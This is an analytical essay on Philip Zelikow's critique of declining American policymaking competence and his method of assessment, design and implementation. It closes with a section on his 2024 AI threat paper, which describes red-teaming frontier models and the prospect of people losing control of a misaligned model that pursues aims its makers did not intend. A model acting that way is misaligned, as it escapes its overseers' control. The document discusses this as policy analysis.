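# Philip Zelikow on Policy Competence, and His Method Applied to AI

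## What Zelikow says American government lost, and whether he is right

Philip Zelikow is an American historian and former official. According to his career record at the University of Virginia, he litigated civil rights cases in Texas, held diplomatic posts, worked on German unification in George H. W. Bush's White House, and directed the 9/11 Commission, the federal inquiry into the 2001 attacks. He has read government papers in the archives as a scholar and in office as an official they were written for, and his view of American policymaking comes from comparing the two.

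In *To Regain Policy Competence* (2019), an essay for the *Texas National Security Review*, Zelikow argued that American policymaking, under both Republicans and Democrats, is much worse than it was for much of the twentieth century. He said Americans had lost a set of working skills that they never turned into a method but could learn again. In 2024 he co-wrote a Hoover Institution paper on the threats that artificial intelligence may pose.

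### Hardware and software

Zelikow distinguishes the *hardware* of policymaking from its *software*. The hardware is the structures, laws and formal procedures of government, such as the powers of Congress or the division of duties among departments. The software is the habits and methods people use to assess problems, design actions and carry them out. Writers on government failure mostly look at the hardware. In Zelikow's experience, the software causes failures at least as often, and good software is one of the few protections a country has when its hardware is bad.

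His example is the law. Americans quarrel constantly over legal matters, but the country does reasonably well at upholding the rule of law. One reason, he thinks, is that lawyers share firm norms about proper reasoning and competent research. These norms do not stop partisanship or corruption, but they give everyone a common vocabulary and make it easier to catch a weak argument or a gap in the evidence. People who design public policy have no comparable habits. Adriel Hampton, who wrote a response to the essay, found the example incomplete, because no amount of legal training would make people obey the law if they stopped trusting it. His objection is fair, since a profession's habits are effective only while the public accepts the institution they serve.

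Much of the software Zelikow has in mind is *staff work*, meaning the written analysis, estimates, records and draft guidance that officials prepare for decision-makers. He explains its decay with three premises about training. The first is that most senior and mid-level officials are not trained to analyze a problem in order to act on it, write out a policy design, or adapt a policy as they carry it out. In the Niskanen Center's *How America Can Become a "Can Do" Country Again, with Philip Zelikow* (2021), an interview by Geoff Kabaservice, he gave the example of the National Security Council staff, who advise the president on foreign policy but may start work without a single day's instruction in how to develop a policy. The second is that some individuals are gifted at this work, but their skill stays personal until a profession turns it into a canon that others can study. The third is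 that even if some graduate school had such a canon, which he doubts, most future officials would never enroll there.

Figures on graduates' first jobs bear on that last premise. Chetkovich (2001), in *Winning the Best and Brightest*, cites a survey of several policy and administration programs in which 76 percent of the class of 1974 went into the public sector at graduation, against 49 percent of the class of 1993. In the Harvard Kennedy School's public policy class of 2000, 34 percent took government jobs and 42 percent went to private employers. More recently, Georgetown McCourt School's *Employment Outcomes* puts 43 percent of its 2024 graduates in the public sector and 28 percent in the private. These figures show that a great many people with policy degrees work outside the public sector, but the premise is about the share of officials who hold such a degree. On that share, Zelikow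 says only that law, business and the other older schools still supply the great majority of officials.

### From wartime staffs to policy schools

Before the Second World War the United States had little formal preparation for high-level policy work. American diplomats did not have to pass examinations until the mid-1920s, and the new schools of public administration taught accounting, personnel management and the social sciences. Zelikow places the high point of American policy work in the 1940s and traces it to sources outside the universities.

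American business was one source of this competence. Engineers and tinkerers shaped the culture of the big firms. Bill Knudsen of General Motors, for example, had started out in bicycle and auto parts and understood both product design and the shop floor. The army was another source, because George Marshall, its wartime chief of staff, wanted strategic managers. He raised his most trusted planner, Dwight Eisenhower, to top command in 1942, and the two often removed staff officers who performed badly. The Americans also copied the British, who had spent years weighing rival claims on ships, manpower and supplies across the world. In the Niskanen Center interview, Zelikow traces the British system back to the Committee of Imperial Defence and to Maurice Hankey, the official who did most to build it.

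Staffs produced an enormous amount of paper. They wrote estimates, routinely kept minutes, argued over priorities and drafted directives with a precision that, Zelikow says, a lawyer would envy. In the War Department, the people who planned an operation also had to be able to turn the plan into action. He sees the same quality in the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Western Europe. He admires its details more than its generosity. The Europeans helped work out the program, each country had a local fund for purchases, and skeptical congressmen found something in it for businesses in their districts. When Congress created the National Security Council in 1947, the council's designers had the British War Cabinet in mind. That model made President Truman distrust the idea, because he could see that it would constrain him.

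Zelikow acknowledges that wartime Washington was quarrelsome and wasteful, and that some of its mistakes were deadly. People picked up the skills by trial and error and passed them on by imitation and apprenticeship, but nobody made them into a course. The habits lasted for another generation or so, then began to disappear as the people who had them left.

By then the universities had turned their attention to economic analysis. In the 1960s economists in Robert McNamara's Defense Department were comparing programs by their costs and benefits, and President Johnson ordered the domestic departments to do the same. Michigan and Harvard rebuilt their schools of public administration around "public policy" in 1968, and Berkeley opened a new school in the same academic year. Their core courses concentrated on microeconomics, statistics and related techniques such as game theory. By Zelikow's count,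 economics and statistics made up 16 of the 30 first-year core credits in the Kennedy School's master's degree in public policy in 2019. Zelikow, who had chaired part of that core in the 1990s, recalls that some of the school's founders were discontented. One of them, Richard Neustadt, complained that the faculty wanted to join the "third best economics department in Cambridge."

Older kinds of training survived the turn to economics. Stokes, in *The Changing Environment of Education for Public Service*, compares the field to a residential hotel that each new owner redecorates without throwing anything away, so that training in administration, policy and management continued together. Zelikow grants part of this, and thinks well of the modern teaching of public management. The schools' turn to economics can explain why nothing replaced apprenticeship, but not why apprenticeship failed, since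 the schools had never taught that craft and, by Zelikow's own account, trained only a minority of officials.

Zelikow says that studies of alumni cast serious doubt on this curriculum, because graduates wished they had learned more about subjects such as policy design. His endnote cites two articles on the Kennedy School. One is Chetkovich's *What's in a Sector?* (2003), whose subtitle refers to students' career plans. According to her 2001 report, Chetkovich sent questionnaires to the 164 people who entered the public policy program in the fall of 1998. She received 126 replies (77 percent) and interviewed 26 of the students. Asked to pick the five skills they most wanted from a long list, the students chose policy design more often than any other. At the end of the first year, 104 of them answered a second survey, and well under half said they had developed any skill in policy design.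 Most of the gains they reported were in economics and statistics.

This fits Zelikow's complaint, but the respondents were students halfway through a two-year degree, and many had yet to learn what a government job would require. Their views of the school's "Spring Exercise" show how much that matters. In the exercise, students play government staff who must digest a current problem, write memos and brief a senior official under time pressure. One student objected that it taught them to study issues superficially and summarize them for someone else, which is close to what Zelikow says about classroom memo-writing. But students heading for public-sector careers were considerably more likely than the others to count the exercise among their most valuable courses.

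The other article in Zelikow's note, by Mark Henderson and Carol Chetkovich (2014), did study alumni. They compared the skills that graduates of the Kennedy School's public policy program used in different kinds of work. Communication and systematic thinking about problems were useful everywhere. Graduates in government and nonprofit organizations used policy design and political analysis more, while those in private firms used economics more. These findings support Zelikow better than the regrets he mentions, because they suggest that a core built on economics best suits graduates who leave public service.

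Meanwhile, law schools became a main source of people for policy jobs. Zelikow credits lawyers with clear writing and care over facts, but he worries that they learn to select evidence for one side and to advise on what an official *can* do, when the harder question is what the official *should* do. A government of lawyers also tends to put process first, which leads to more meetings and worse written analysis. Zelikow is not entirely consistent about his old profession. In the Niskanen Center interview, he said that a really good trial lawyer can make the other side's case about as well as his own, and he counted that habit among the causes of an open mind.

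Office routines changed too. Eisenhower and his secretary of state almost always wrote down what they had said to each other, even when they had met alone. Henry Kissinger's staff left excellent records of about 15,000 of his meetings and telephone calls. These habits were fading by the 1980s, and Zelikow says that good records of meetings among American officials are now rare. He thinks this is because good records are hard work, and people stop making them once nobody insists. He rejects officials' usual explanation, the fear of leaks, because leaks also infuriated the wartime generation, who kept minutes anyway. Diplomats and the armed services had once supplied the morning news that top officials read, but from the 1960s the CIA gradually took over. By the 2000s the State Department had abolished its own daily report, although nobody had ever decided that presidents should see the world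 mainly through intelligence agencies.

### The signs of poor staff work

Zelikow's description of the present state of affairs doubles as a checklist. A reader with a policy paper in hand, or a seat in the meeting, can look for these signs:

- The paper describes what is going on, says something about process, and then jumps to what "we" want and a set of talking points.
- Whatever analysis it contains rarely rises above the level of a newspaper opinion piece.
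- Slides have replaced prose.
- High-level meetings keep multiplying, because the papers are too thin to support a decision.
- Work that a department could have finished moves up to a few overworked principals, the officials at cabinet level.
- Nobody writes a proper record of what the meeting said or decided.

These faults reinforce one another. When the papers are poor, principals have to settle matters by talking, and decisions made that way are hard to delegate. Senior people in the agencies then notice that their views count for little and put less effort into the next paper.

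Some outside evidence supports the upward drift. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Strategic Planning for the Next President* (2016) found that most credible accounts of the Obama years described foreign policymaking as highly centralized in the Oval Office. But it attributed the problem to the president and his way of making decisions. If that is right, the next president could reverse the drift simply by working differently, whereas if Zelikow is right, a president who tried to delegate would find few people below who knew how to do the work.

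### Whether policymaking got worse, and why

Zelikow did not measure the decline. His evidence, as he told Kabaservice, is the stark contrast he sees between staff papers from the 1940s and 1950s, which he read in the archives, and papers from recent years, which he read in office. Few people can make that comparison, so his testimony carries weight but is hard to check. A proper test would have experienced readers grade randomly chosen papers on similar subjects from both periods without knowing the dates. Zelikow says he knows of no published American work on staffing practices comparable to the extensive British research. He does cite others who think government has deteriorated, including the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and a 2003 commission on the public service led by Paul Volcker, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. But in the passages he quotes, they are judging government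 as a whole.

The starting point also matters, because a comparison that began in 1916 would make the mid-century look like the exception. Zelikow calls the 1940s a relative high point, and his research on the First World War shows how poor American staff work had been before then. In late 1916 Woodrow Wilson wanted to broker a peace. Theodore Roosevelt had mediated between Russia and Japan only about ten years earlier, but by Zelikow's account nobody in the government tried to find out for Wilson how Roosevelt had done it.

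In an endnote, Zelikow reports that officials from the Obama administration remember two bodies of excellent written work: the preparation for the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden and the support for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. He thinks these stand out because the norm was so much lower, and he may well be right. But they also show that the government still had people who could do such work, so it may have lost the habit and expectation of doing it more than the ability.

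Vietnam is an awkward case for Zelikow because he praises the policy papers from the war but says the decisions were bad. The papers are in the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of American decisions on the war that McNamara ordered. Zelikow calls them long, detailed and rigorous, and he suspects that officials who worked on Iraq or Afghanistan may never have seen anything like them. He replies to the difficulty that the papers set out the dilemmas with unusual clarity, and that a government able to examine its own failures so thoroughly had something worth keeping. He mentions similar inquiries after the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Ford administration's swine flu vaccinations. This is a good defense of the papers as a means of learning afterward, but it gives less support to the claim that better papers lead to better policy, which his essay depends on.

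Hampton's main example raises the same difficulty. About twelve hours before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers from the contractor Thiokol, who were already worried about the O-rings that sealed the booster rockets, told NASA managers of their concerns about the cold. The managers judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle exploded. Hampton concludes that better training for leaders is not enough and that citizens must take part in decisions, though he ends by recommending software for managing messages from constituents. It is hard to see what constituents could have added about O-rings. The engineers had supplied the analysis, but their superiors were unwilling to act on it, and a higher standard of staff work does not guarantee that willingness.

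Many people who agree that American competence has fallen would blame politics first. William Burns, a diplomat who had served ten secretaries of state, blamed polarization in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2020). He wrote that the government could not pass a budget and that partisanship was destroying the apolitical role of diplomats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Checks Out* describes presidents who rarely seek Congress's support on foreign policy and get little from the opposing party when they do.

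The same argument came up when Zelikow (2023) restated his case in *Foreign Affairs*, in *The Atrophy of American Statecraft*. Drezner's *The Trajectory of American Statecraft and Kids These Days* quotes at length a reply by the *Slate* columnist Fred Kaplan. In Zelikow's golden age, Kaplan points out, party leaders chose and funded candidates, which gave presidents a hold over their party's legislators. When Kaplan wrote, President Biden could not get a $60 billion aid package for Ukraine through Congress even though a majority of legislators favored it. Kaplan adds that the problems are harder now, and that today's officials, who include many more economists, environmental experts and medical teams, are in many ways more adept than their predecessors.

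Zelikow has never denied that structure matters. In *The U.S. foreign service isn't suited for the 21st century*, a 2020 article, he wrote that institutions made for another age had atrophied. In the 2019 essay he claims only that structures and polarized politics are not the whole story, which is easy to accept but leaves open how much they explain. Policies where Congress was not the main obstacle can help answer that. The occupation of Iraq and the war in Afghanistan reveal more about the quality of staff work than a stalled aid bill does, because the executive branch had wide freedom to act. The faults Zelikow lists, such as vague objectives, a weak grasp of what organizations can do and badly managed contractors, lay largely within its control. And if presidents now act alone as often as the Council on Foreign Relations suggests, more depends on the people who prepare their decisions.

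Kaplan's point about specialists does not fully answer Zelikow's argument either. Zelikow compares policymaking to engineering, and says that chemical engineering is more than applied chemistry. A department can hire excellent economists and doctors and still have nobody who can turn what they know into a plan.

Drezner, a professor at the Fletcher School, where Zelikow took his doctorate, disputes that there has been a decline. He points out that American diplomats strengthened ties with the Philippines and helped to avert a coup in Guatemala. His graduates tell him that they use a great deal of their training in government. He also suspects that Zelikow, like other people nearing old age, is finding fault with the young. Two successes prove little, but so does a list of failures, and neither man counts both. Drezner takes Zelikow to mean that the schools have stopped teaching statecraft,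 but Zelikow argued in the 2019 essay that they never taught the craft of the 1940s.

Results are a poor guide to skill because they also depend on power. Eliot Cohen, in *The Return of Statecraft* (2022), argues that the United States was once so strong that it could get most of what it wanted however competent it was. If he is right, a government of constant ability would seem to decline as its rivals grew. Zelikow took a similar position in 2023, writing that the lack of competence went back decades but the times had become more dangerous.

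Zelikow, who was then directing a planning group for a national commission on Covid, called the pandemic a vivid illustration of his essay. Burns had already blamed polarization for the failure to bring the world together against the virus. Both explanations fit. The pandemic could have served as a test between them, but neither man's account offers a way to tell a badly designed response from one that politics had undermined.

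Some of the disagreement is about what "policymaking" covers. In their podcast episode on the essay, *We Just Don't Make Policy Like We Used To*, Marlowe, McGrath and Preble (2019) asked whether policymaking had got worse or only its implementation, and whether implementation is part of policymaking. Zelikow thinks it is, along with assessing the situation and designing the action, so by his definition a sound plan that fails in the field is bad policymaking. That is a sensible standard for officials, but under it almost any failure can count as evidence of decline, including failures the planners could have done little to prevent.

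## How to assess a situation, design a policy, and learn to do both

Zelikow wants officials to have something like the card engineering students often carry in their wallets, which lists the steps of a design process. In *To Regain Policy Competence* he offers a template with three parts: assessment, design and implementation. An *assessment* is a judgment of what is going on, what matters about it, and whether anything can be done. *Design* means choosing objectives, a theory of how to reach them, and who does what and when. *Implementation* means carrying out the policy in local conditions and using what people learn there to correct the assessment and the design.

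Zelikow sees the template as a checklist that gives officials some protection against the many claims on their attention, and he warns that learning the steps is much easier than applying them. He does not specify a document for each step, but he puts so much weight on written staff work that it makes sense to ask what each step should produce in writing and how a reader could tell that the step had gone wrong.

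### Assessment

An assessment combines a judgment about reality (what is going on?), a judgment about values (what do we care about?) and a first judgment about action (can we do something about this?). The first two also cover what the other side believes and wants, since that is part of the situation. The judgment about action is still a rough guess, but it affects everything later because people give little attention to a problem they think is hopeless.

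Good assessment, according to Zelikow, has four elements:

- detailed knowledge of the issue, which need not come from a professional specialist;
- a breakdown of the overall judgment into the presumptions it rests on;
- tools for testing those presumptions, such as sorting them into known, unknown and presumed, writing out several scenarios, or assigning probabilities;
- a team with the expertise and rigor that the case requires.

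The Covid pandemic shows how the breakdown works. Suppose an official in early 2020 had written, "The Centers for Disease Control will set up nationwide testing." The official would have been assuming that the CDC had the authority to run such a program and some experience of doing so. In the Hoover Institution's *“Lessons” of the Past?* (2025), a public conversation about the uses of history, Zelikow argued that it had neither. By his account, the American public health system took shape around 1890 to deal with diseases such as yellow fever and cholera, and it left executive power with the states and counties. The CDC was added in the 1940s as a research body to advise them. Asking it for a national testing program, he said, was like asking a university's biology department for one. He also claimed that nobody running the government in 2020 understood this. That is hard to check, though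 he knows the material well from leading a large private investigation of the pandemic.

A written assessment should list its presumptions, with the evidence for each and what would change the writer's mind. The usual mistake is to treat a presumption as known because everyone involved shares it. A reader can suspect this mistake when the assessment presents facts and guesses in the same tone or describes only one possible future.

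Another mistake is to begin with a favorite solution. Francis Fukuyama's *What's Wrong with Public Policy Education* (The American Interest, 2018) describes a group in India that promoted electric cars to cut carbon emissions. India relied on coal for its additional electricity, so by Fukuyama's account the cars would have increased emissions. The group had assumed that electricity was cleaner than gasoline without checking whether this was true in India.

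### Direct knowledge and analogy

The history of the CDC is an example of what Zelikow calls direct knowledge, which is the backstory of the people, institutions and issue an official is dealing with. Reasoning by analogy is indirect because it infers what to do now from a different episode. Zelikow thinks people neglect direct knowledge because it takes more work, and use analogies instead.

He developed these ideas with Ernest May, a Harvard historian, and the two taught courses on them together. In a 1962 essay, May distinguished foreign policy that people calculate from foreign policy that follows axioms they already hold, and he thought those axioms were nearly always historical. Zelikow sums up what they taught about this in one rule: "Analogies suggest possibilities, not probabilities." An analogy should add to the list of things that might happen, and it does harm when it makes people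 think they already know what will happen.

Kennedy's advisers used both kinds of reasoning during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told President Kennedy that one option was almost as bad as appeasing Hitler at Munich. Kennedy relied more on Llewellyn Thompson, a diplomat with long experience of the Soviet Union who knew how its leaders thought. Zelikow, who has worked on the secret recordings of the meetings, thinks Thompson's advice was probably the most influential.

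Analogies have also misled whole countries. In the 1930s, leading historians blamed bankers and arms makers for drawing the United States into the First World War in 1917. Zelikow thinks they were wrong, but Congress responded with laws against lending money or selling arms to countries at war. These laws later hampered President Roosevelt when he wanted to help Britain against Hitler.

Zelikow's example of history used well is harder to fit to his rule. Ben Bernanke, who had studied the Great Depression as an economic historian, led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. He had concluded that a failure of international cooperation had deepened the Depression, so he supplied dollars to foreign central banks through extensive swap agreements. Bernanke did more than note a possibility, since he expected the same causes to have the same effects. He differed from the legislators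 of the 1930s in the quality of his history, so a better rule might be to trust an analogy only as far as one understands why the earlier episode turned out as it did.

Zelikow also distrusts probabilities. Suppose researchers have 300 truly comparable cases, and some outcome occurred in 63 percent of them. He calls it a fallacy to conclude that the outcome has a 63 percent chance in case 301. He says the figure can be used to predict how the next 300 cases should divide, but every policy problem is a single new case. This goes too far, because 63 percent is the best estimate available if an official knows nothing that sets the new case apart. Insurers price individual policies on the same reasoning. Usually the official knows something else about the case and should adjust the estimate. Zelikow recommended this in 2019, when his tools for assessment included comparing how often something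 had happened elsewhere with whatever made the present case different.

His better objection is that policymakers are supposed to change the odds, not merely report them. But to choose between two actions, they still have to judge how much each would change the odds.

### Design: objectives and theories of action

Design begins with an *operational objective*, which turns a value into a concrete working definition of success. For example, if the value is "fair trade", the operational objective would specify what has to be true, and by when, for the government to conclude that trade has become fair.

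Zelikow's example is the Trump administration's tariffs on China. Writing in September 2019, he said that nobody could tell what their operational objective was, and he listed several that were possible. He did not work out the policies that would follow from each one, but it is easy to see how much they would differ:

| Possible objective | What success might look like | What the tariffs would have to do |
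|---|---|---|
| A deal that reconnects the two economies on fairer terms | China accepts specific commitments and keeps them | Serve as a bargaining chip, which the United States gives up when China complies |
| Separation of the two economies | Imports of chosen goods from China fall below a set level | Stay in place long enough for companies to move their supply chains |
| More American manufacturing jobs | Factory employment rises by a stated number | Favor American factories over those in third countries, while sparing the parts that American factories import |
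| A smaller deficit with China | The deficit falls by a stated amount | Reduce imports, or press China to buy more American goods |

The first two objectives conflict. China will make concessions only if it believes the tariffs will then be lifted, but companies won't move their factories unless they expect the tariffs to last. An administration that tries to convince both China and the companies may fail with both. Meeting the deficit objective also would not necessarily meet the jobs objective, because large Chinese purchases of soybeans would reduce the deficit without creating factory jobs.

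Zelikow concluded that the policy was incoherent. But an outsider cannot easily tell a government with no objective from one hiding its objective to keep the other side guessing. The test works best inside government, where an official can ask to see the written definition of success.

Officials often have reasons to avoid writing one. *Doctrine for Engineering Foreign Policy*, a guide from fp21, a nonprofit that works to improve the State Department, points out that setting vague goals and looking for signs of progress afterward is safer for an official's career. Sometimes officials treat an activity as the goal. Kumar Garg, who worked on science policy in the White House, told Schneider in *Doing Big Things in Policy* about an office that was bringing sixty mayors to Washington. When he asked what the goal of the visit was, the staff said the visit was the goal.

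The fp21 guide also suggests a way to choose among goals. Officials score each one out of ten for importance, tractability (the likelihood of success) and neglectedness, then add up the scores. A new nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for instance, might score 8, 2 and 7, for a total of 17. Adding is questionable, because a goal that scored 6, 6 and 5 would also get 17 even though it is far more likely to succeed. Multiplying gives 112 for the treaty and 180 for the other goal, which better reflects that an important goal is worth little effort if nothing can be done about it.

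The next part of a design is the *theory of action*, the presumed link between the means and the objective. The fp21 guide recommends writing it as a chain of if-then statements. In its example, if the United States makes military aid to a government conditional on the presence of election observers, the government will probably admit them. If observers are present, the government will respect the opposition's rights, and the election will be free and fair. Once the chain is written out, the second statement looks weak, because a government can cheat in ways that observers do not see or can ignore their report. A memo that said only "promote free and fair elections" would have hidden the problem. A theory of action for the tariffs would need to explain why a tax on imports would lead a company to build a factory in Ohio instead of Vietnam.

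### Choreography and the Marshall Plan

The last part of a design is the *choreography*, which sets out who does what and when, using which instruments and institutions. Zelikow's main example is the Marshall Plan.

The plan's local funds, known as counterpart funds, show how much a detail can matter. Much of the American aid arrived as goods, which European buyers paid for in their own currencies. The money went into a fund in each country that could pay for further recovery work. One shipment could therefore supply something that a country short of dollars could not afford to import, and also raise local money for recovery. The planners also had the Europeans find new ways to cooperate with each other, which gave them a stake in the program's success.

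These details reflected a decision about priorities. Many Americans wanted the government to back its favored side in China's civil war, but the administration committed its resources to Western Europe instead. A paper that recommended helping both would have been easier to agree on but much less useful.

Zelikow makes a convincing case that the design was skillful. But he does not try to separate its effect from that of the money, so the example is better evidence of what a good choreography contains than of how much it achieves.

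A choreography should name the office responsible for each action, the date, and the resources required. It goes wrong when planners assume that an organization can do something it has never done, as with the CDC and testing. The warning sign is a sentence that doesn't say who will act, such as "testing should be expanded."

### Implementation

Zelikow says less about implementation than about design, but he insists that implementation cannot be a separate final stage. He notes that most of the important Allied innovations in military technology during the Second World War were second-generation designs, new or improved models that were not in production when the war began. Agencies and companies developed them by constantly studying what had gone wrong with earlier models.

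Planners can learn things about implementation that change a policy before it starts. Fukuyama gives the example of a carbon tax. Many economists consider it the most efficient way to reduce emissions, but oil companies, truckers and ordinary drivers oppose it. If planners studied who would support the tax and who would block it, they might find that it has no chance. They would then have to choose a less efficient policy, or even a different objective.

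Lohman and Spokojny (2025) make the fullest attempt to adapt Zelikow's ideas to a particular department in *From Strategy to Action*. Both have served as American diplomats, and Spokojny founded fp21. They report that the State Department writes more than 200 strategic plans on a four-year cycle, but very few of them influence how it spends its time and money day to day. They propose that bureaus and embassies choose a few concrete objectives for the next 6 to 12 months, record evidence as they go, and regularly ask which assumptions should change.

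Planners can test their theory of action by keeping a log that compares what they expected with what happened. If the reports list meetings held and money spent but never mention the objective, nobody is testing the theory. But the fp21 guide warns that if a design keeps changing, it was probably too detailed at the start.

A former ambassador who commented on the guide was sympathetic but doubtful. He said the main benefit of his own embassy's plans was that people spent a couple of days thinking about what they were trying to accomplish. Then unexpected events and the host country's own aims got in the way. His objection is stronger against four-year plans than against short-term objectives that officials revise often, but no method will make another government cooperate.

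### Where the method came from

The four elements of assessment come from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, and from how the two men and Zelikow later developed and taught its ideas. Zelikow says his article "Foreign Policy Engineering" (1994) contained "earlier and different versions" of the design framework. The article's title refers only to foreign policy, but by 2019 he was offering the method for public problems of every kind. He recommended probability estimates in 2019 but warned against them in 2025.

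Others have arrived at similar lists. After years of difficult fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US Army added "design" to its field manual, and an officer's guide reduced it to four questions: what is going on, what end state is desired, what theory of action will get there, and how to act and speak accordingly. Fukuyama's scheme also has three stages, and he calls it common sense. Because the steps are widely shared, the value of Zelikow's proposal depends mostly on whether people can learn to do them well.

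### Thick cases and a portable curriculum

Zelikow wants students to practice on *thick cases*, detailed studies of a single policy episode that a class works on for weeks. He learned the approach as a student at Harvard in the early 1980s, in a course that May and Neustadt taught together. Students mostly read sets of documents about one decision, such as the American intervention in Vietnam, rather than broad histories, and then discussed how well the officials had reasoned. Zelikow compares this to learning about life from good novels, because both give readers secondhand experience detailed enough to learn from.

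Most college courses prefer thin cases that fit into a single class. Zelikow criticizes these, along with the short "options" papers that students write in imitation of government memos. Teachers keep the papers to the length of a newspaper opinion piece, supposedly to suit busy officials, and students never have to deal with the details of a policy instrument or a place. He is right about what such papers leave out, but officials do need to write quickly. Garg describes having two hours to write a document whose words somebody very important then spoke. Students could learn both skills by working on a case for a month and then summarizing it on one page.

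He also objects to simulations that squeeze months of work into a few days, and he thinks simulations turn into theater when the case lacks detail. He quotes Barbara Bodine, a retired diplomat, who compared diplomacy in simulations to medicine on the TV show *ER*. His own curriculum still includes role-playing, to help students understand other people's perspectives and practice negotiation.

*Suez Deconstructed*, by Zelikow and May, is close to the kind of case Zelikow has in mind. It covers the crisis of 1956, when Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt after it had nationalized the Suez Canal. The book divides the crisis into three phases and tells each one separately from the viewpoints of six governments. According to a review in War on the Rocks, this limits readers to what each government knew. Readers then examine the judgments about values, reality and action that make up an assessment.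 Zelikow describes the book as "a sort of simulator," according to the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*.

It therefore works well as a thick case for assessment and for choosing a course of action. An international crisis gives less practice in running a program for years, with budgets and contractors, so a course would also need a case like the Marshall Plan.

Since most officials train in other fields, Zelikow would offer them a flexible curriculum to add to the path they have already chosen, rather than a new degree. It would teach the analysis of detailed information and a conscious design process, then give students long projects in which they deal with budgets, write public statements and plan how to carry out a policy. He cites James Conant as a precedent. Conant, a president of Harvard, considered its school of public administration his greatest failure. He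 thought that such teaching should draw on the whole university and should not separate administration from the content of policy.

### Evidence that the skills can be taught

Zelikow's best evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting experiment that ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from an American intelligence research agency. More than 25,000 forecasters made over a million predictions about world events. He reports that talented generalists often outperformed specialists, carefully designed training improved accuracy, and well-run teams did better than individuals. He does not say how much the training helped, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for it.

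The project supports part of his method, since forecasting is a tool of assessment and the finding about teams matches another of his four elements. But it fits poorly with his later warning about probabilities, because its forecasters put probabilities on single events and training made them better at it.

We can learn much less about design from these results. Researchers can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but a policy design is harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened under a different policy, and a good design can fail through bad luck. Researchers could still test design training by randomly assigning students to a course on thick cases or to an ordinary one, then asking experienced officials to grade their plans without knowing who took which. Zelikow says teachers have tried his framework in classrooms at Harvard and elsewhere, but he gives no results.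 In 2019 he and sixteen others signed Stanford FSI's *Statement on Education for Public Problem Solving*, which admitted that they had no common program yet for teaching these skills. Lohman and Spokojny suggest a pilot in a few bureaus and embassies, which would be a useful start.

Some fellowships already teach comparable skills on the job. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people in government or think tanks for up to two years to work on AI and other emerging technologies. Its fellows include lawyers and people with doctorates in machine learning. Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon told Schneider about a technology entrepreneur who thought everyone started with an outcome and worked backward, so he saw no need for a special term for it. Three months after moving to Washington, he had changed his mind, because he kept meeting people who had a portfolio of topics but no operational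 objective, meaning no result they were trying to achieve.

Zwetsloot and Garg believe that immersion works, and Garg says that fellows ask different questions after two months in government. Their evidence is anecdotal, but the approach resembles the apprenticeship that trained officials in the 1940s. Like those officials, though, fellows learn whatever their host office practices, so someone placed in an office that writes poor papers may learn to write them too.

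## The 2024 proposal for AI threat assessment and allied defense

Five years after his essay on policy competence, Zelikow took up a problem that governments had only begun to study. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States and its allies to prepare for what their worst enemies might do with the most advanced AI. Zelikow wrote the paper with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. They published it on December 4, 2024, a month after Donald Trump won his second term, and wanted work to start in 2025.

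The paper does not mention the 2019 essay, so sorting the paper's contents into assessment and design is an outsider's interpretation. It is a fair one, because Zelikow said in an interview with the Hoover Institution that he and his co-authors had written the paper to offer "a blueprint for action", and his own method specifies what such a blueprint should contain.

### Two threats and a gap

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Zelikow and his co-authors want the US government to take formal responsibility for evaluating two threats from such models. One is that the worst people and governments in the world will use them, for example to make biological weapons or attack computer networks. The other is that people will lose control of a *misaligned* model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

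In 2024 most government work on AI focused on private companies' products. Britain and the United States had each set up an *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced AI models. (Both governments have since renamed theirs.) The institutes were little more than a year old and had begun testing models before their release by three leading companies.

Zelikow and colleagues praise the institutes but point out that product tests only show what people could do with the models companies have built. An enemy could train a different model, for a purpose no company would choose, on data no company has, such as military records or satellite readings. Companies have little reason to study such models, because the work is unlikely to make money and they lack the secret intelligence it requires. A government could therefore test every American product perfectly and still know little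 about what its enemies could build. This is the paper's best piece of assessment, because it exposes the easily missed presumption that testing products is enough to assess the threat.

The authors take no position on when *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) will arrive or how dangerous it will be. They define AGI as systems that match or exceed the upper limits of human ability across most or all cognitive tasks, and that may speed up development of still more capable AI. They take the prospect seriously but think predictions about new technologies are usually wrong. Even the computer's inventors expected it to have very limited uses. Zelikow told the Hoover Institution that some leading scientists are alarmed that AI might go rogue and others are not, and "we don't know who's right." He concluded that the government should find out.

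The paper reasonably avoids relying on one forecast and states openly what nobody knows. But it doesn't write out several scenarios or assign probabilities, which are both tools that Zelikow's 2019 method offers for this situation. The omission matters because a government that expected AGI in two years would hire, build and spend very differently from one that expected it in twenty.

### The base camp

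The proposal centers on a "base camp," an independent government capacity to evaluate the worst dangers and guide work on countermeasures. In this metaphor, AGI is the summit. Zelikow and his coauthors leave open whether governments should try to reach it, or push companies to, but they want the base camp in either case.

The unit's staff would work inside and outside the frontier companies while protecting the companies' trade secrets. They would try to get models to do what an enemy could train or manipulate them to do. Some would work with models trained specifically to cause harm, partly so that intelligence agencies could learn the signs of another country doing the same. The unit would not regulate the industry. Although these are matters of national security, Zelikow and his coauthors accept the decision to put civilian institutes in charge, because the rules for secret military work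 tend to obstruct cooperation among allies.

The paper's theory of action for company products can be stated as a chain of if-then statements. If the institutes publish their findings and voluntary guidance, courts will use them to decide whether a company took reasonable care. If courts do so, a company that ignores the guidance will risk ruinous claims, while one that follows it will have some protection from liability, or a "safe harbor". Companies will then take precautions without a law requiring them to.

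The main weakness of relying on liability is that courts usually award damages after the harm, and the paper is about harms so large that no company could pay for them. Fear of bankruptcy may restrain a careful company, but it has less effect on one that is already close to failing or thinks a disaster is very unlikely.

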